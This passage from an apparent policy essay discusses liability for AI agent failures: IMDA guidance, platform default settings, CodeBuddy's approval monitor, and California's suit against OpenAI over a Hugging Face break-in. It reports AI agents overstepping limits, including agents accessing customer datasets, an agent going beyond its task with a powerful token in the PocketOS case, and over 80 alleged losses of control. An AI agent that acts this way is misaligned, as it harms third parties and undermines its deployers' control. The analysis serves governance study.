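| Build AI literacy (six agencies) | No, this is exhortation |

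The shop could follow the advice to have a rate limit by capping refunds at 1,800 an hour and still lose €288,000, so the auditor has to put the actual cap into the loss formula. The advice on low-risk tasks is equally hard to apply. A strict auditor could reject the shop's agent because it handles money and addresses, while a lenient one could approve it because a runaway costs only €400.

Deciding whether an action is reversible also takes judgement, as one of IMDA's case studies shows. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. The agent handles 60 per cent by itself, needs an engineer's approval for 30 per cent and may not handle the remaining 10 per cent. Dayos describes the first group as fully reversible, but that group includes password resets and requests for access.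 If the agent gives an impostor access to a colleague's files, Dayos can withdraw the access, but the impostor will still know what they read. The agent asks the user to confirm each action, but that doesn't help here because the impostor would confirm it.

### Default settings as a test of responsibility

Several organisations are usually involved in running one agent. A model developer trains the model, a platform provider supplies the software or service it runs on, and a deployer puts the agent into use. Under IMDA's framework, which also covers toolmakers and app builders, the deploying organisation remains accountable. The framework advises deployers to set out each party's obligations by contract and to narrow the agent's task if a supplier can't offer controls such as limited keys and logs of tool calls.

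Default settings are a good test of this division of responsibility because the platform provider chooses them and the deployer has to work with them. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal assistants, launched with limited security controls and permissive defaults. IMDA tells deployers to tighten the settings themselves. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy has stricter defaults. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. Its weakness is that approval to run a computer command can be permanent. Tencent relies on a monitor to request approval again when a later command looks suspicious, so the protection depends on the monitor detecting the danger.

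Suppose a platform with 10,000 customers has a dangerous default setting. If each customer needs two hours at €50 an hour to find and change it, the total cost is €1 million, and some customers will never notice the problem. If the platform instead changes the default for €50,000, and 500 customers each spend two hours restoring the wider access they need, the total is €100,000. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which in this example is the platform provider.

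The same reasoning gives a different answer when the facts change.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The deployer left a dangerous default in place | Mainly the platform provider, less so if it gave a clear warning |
| The platform offered no safer setting | The platform provider, and also the deployer if it knew and went ahead |
| The deployer switched off a safe default | The deployer |
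| The model broke clear instructions, using access it had been given | The model developer for the behaviour, the deployer for the access |

PocketOS's loss fits three of these rows, because Railway could have fixed its own defaults beforehand, the agent went beyond its task, and PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could reach it. Blaming only one party would give the others less reason to fix their part of the problem.

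The six agencies helpfully sort their advice by audience, but they address the part on secure defaults to both vendors and operators, so each group could reasonably wait for the other to act.

### Liability as it stands

Businesses can already be liable for what their AI tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The shop should likewise expect to be held liable if its agent makes a false promise.

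In the largest current case, California sued OpenAI, a developer, on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The accusation is thus mainly about the environment around the models. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

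No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its services, and that it has tightened its test environments. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI also argues that the case targets a problem "every major AI lab" faces. Even if that is true, it may not be a good defence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most owners did not supply radios. But that was a negligence case, and California is relying on other laws.

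California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation by both, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. A fine of that size would matter far less than the orders California seeks, which would force OpenAI to change its practices, though a court could count many more violations. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. An auditor should therefore ask suppliers for their full incident records instead of relying on published lists.

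Even if California clearly won, the case would do little to settle how to divide blame between companies, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the test environment and operated the agents. The proposed SAFE AI Act in the US Congress addresses that question more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On that description, if the shop's agent damaged a courier company's booking system, the courier could claim against the developer, but the shop might have to bear its own losses. The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

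### Should the deployer pay?

The argument for holding deployers liable is that their choices determine how severe a failure is. Only the shop knows how many refunds it pays at busy times, so only it can set a sensible cap. The shop also profits from the agent, and if someone else paid for the agent's failures, it would have little reason to spend money on monthly tests. A developer liable for every use of its model would have to inspect thousands of businesses it knows nothing about, or refuse to serve the riskier ones. Financial regulators already take this approach to some extent. The FCA fined Citigroup for its weak controls, although the incident began with a trader's typing error.

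The case against holding the deployer responsible is that it often can't see or change what went wrong. The shop can't inspect the model, compare its failures with those at other shops or create a kind of token that the platform doesn't offer. It may also be unable to pay, so making it solely liable could leave the victims of a large failure with almost no compensation. Small firms also have fewer people to read guidance and change settings. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that compliance costs weigh more heavily on them.

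Putting all the liability on deployers would also repeat the old mistake of blaming only drivers for car crashes. Platform providers and developers could keep selling products with dangerous default settings without paying for the resulting harm.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. A customer who loses money should be able to claim it from the shop, which chose to use the agent and is the only party the customer knows. The shop should then be able to recover a share from any supplier whose default settings or model contributed to the loss. This gives the shop and its suppliers a reason to take care, and spares the customer from working out whose software failed. If losses could exceed what the shop can pay, either the shop needs insurance or the law has to let victims claim directly from the suppliers.

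Contracts can limit how much the shop recovers from its suppliers. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the past year. If the shop pays €50 a month for its platform, it could recover at most €600, even if an unannounced update disabled the payout delay and a runaway agent cost it €4,000. Whoever approves the deployment should read the liability clause beforehand and count any loss above the cap, €3,400 in this example, as the shop's own risk.
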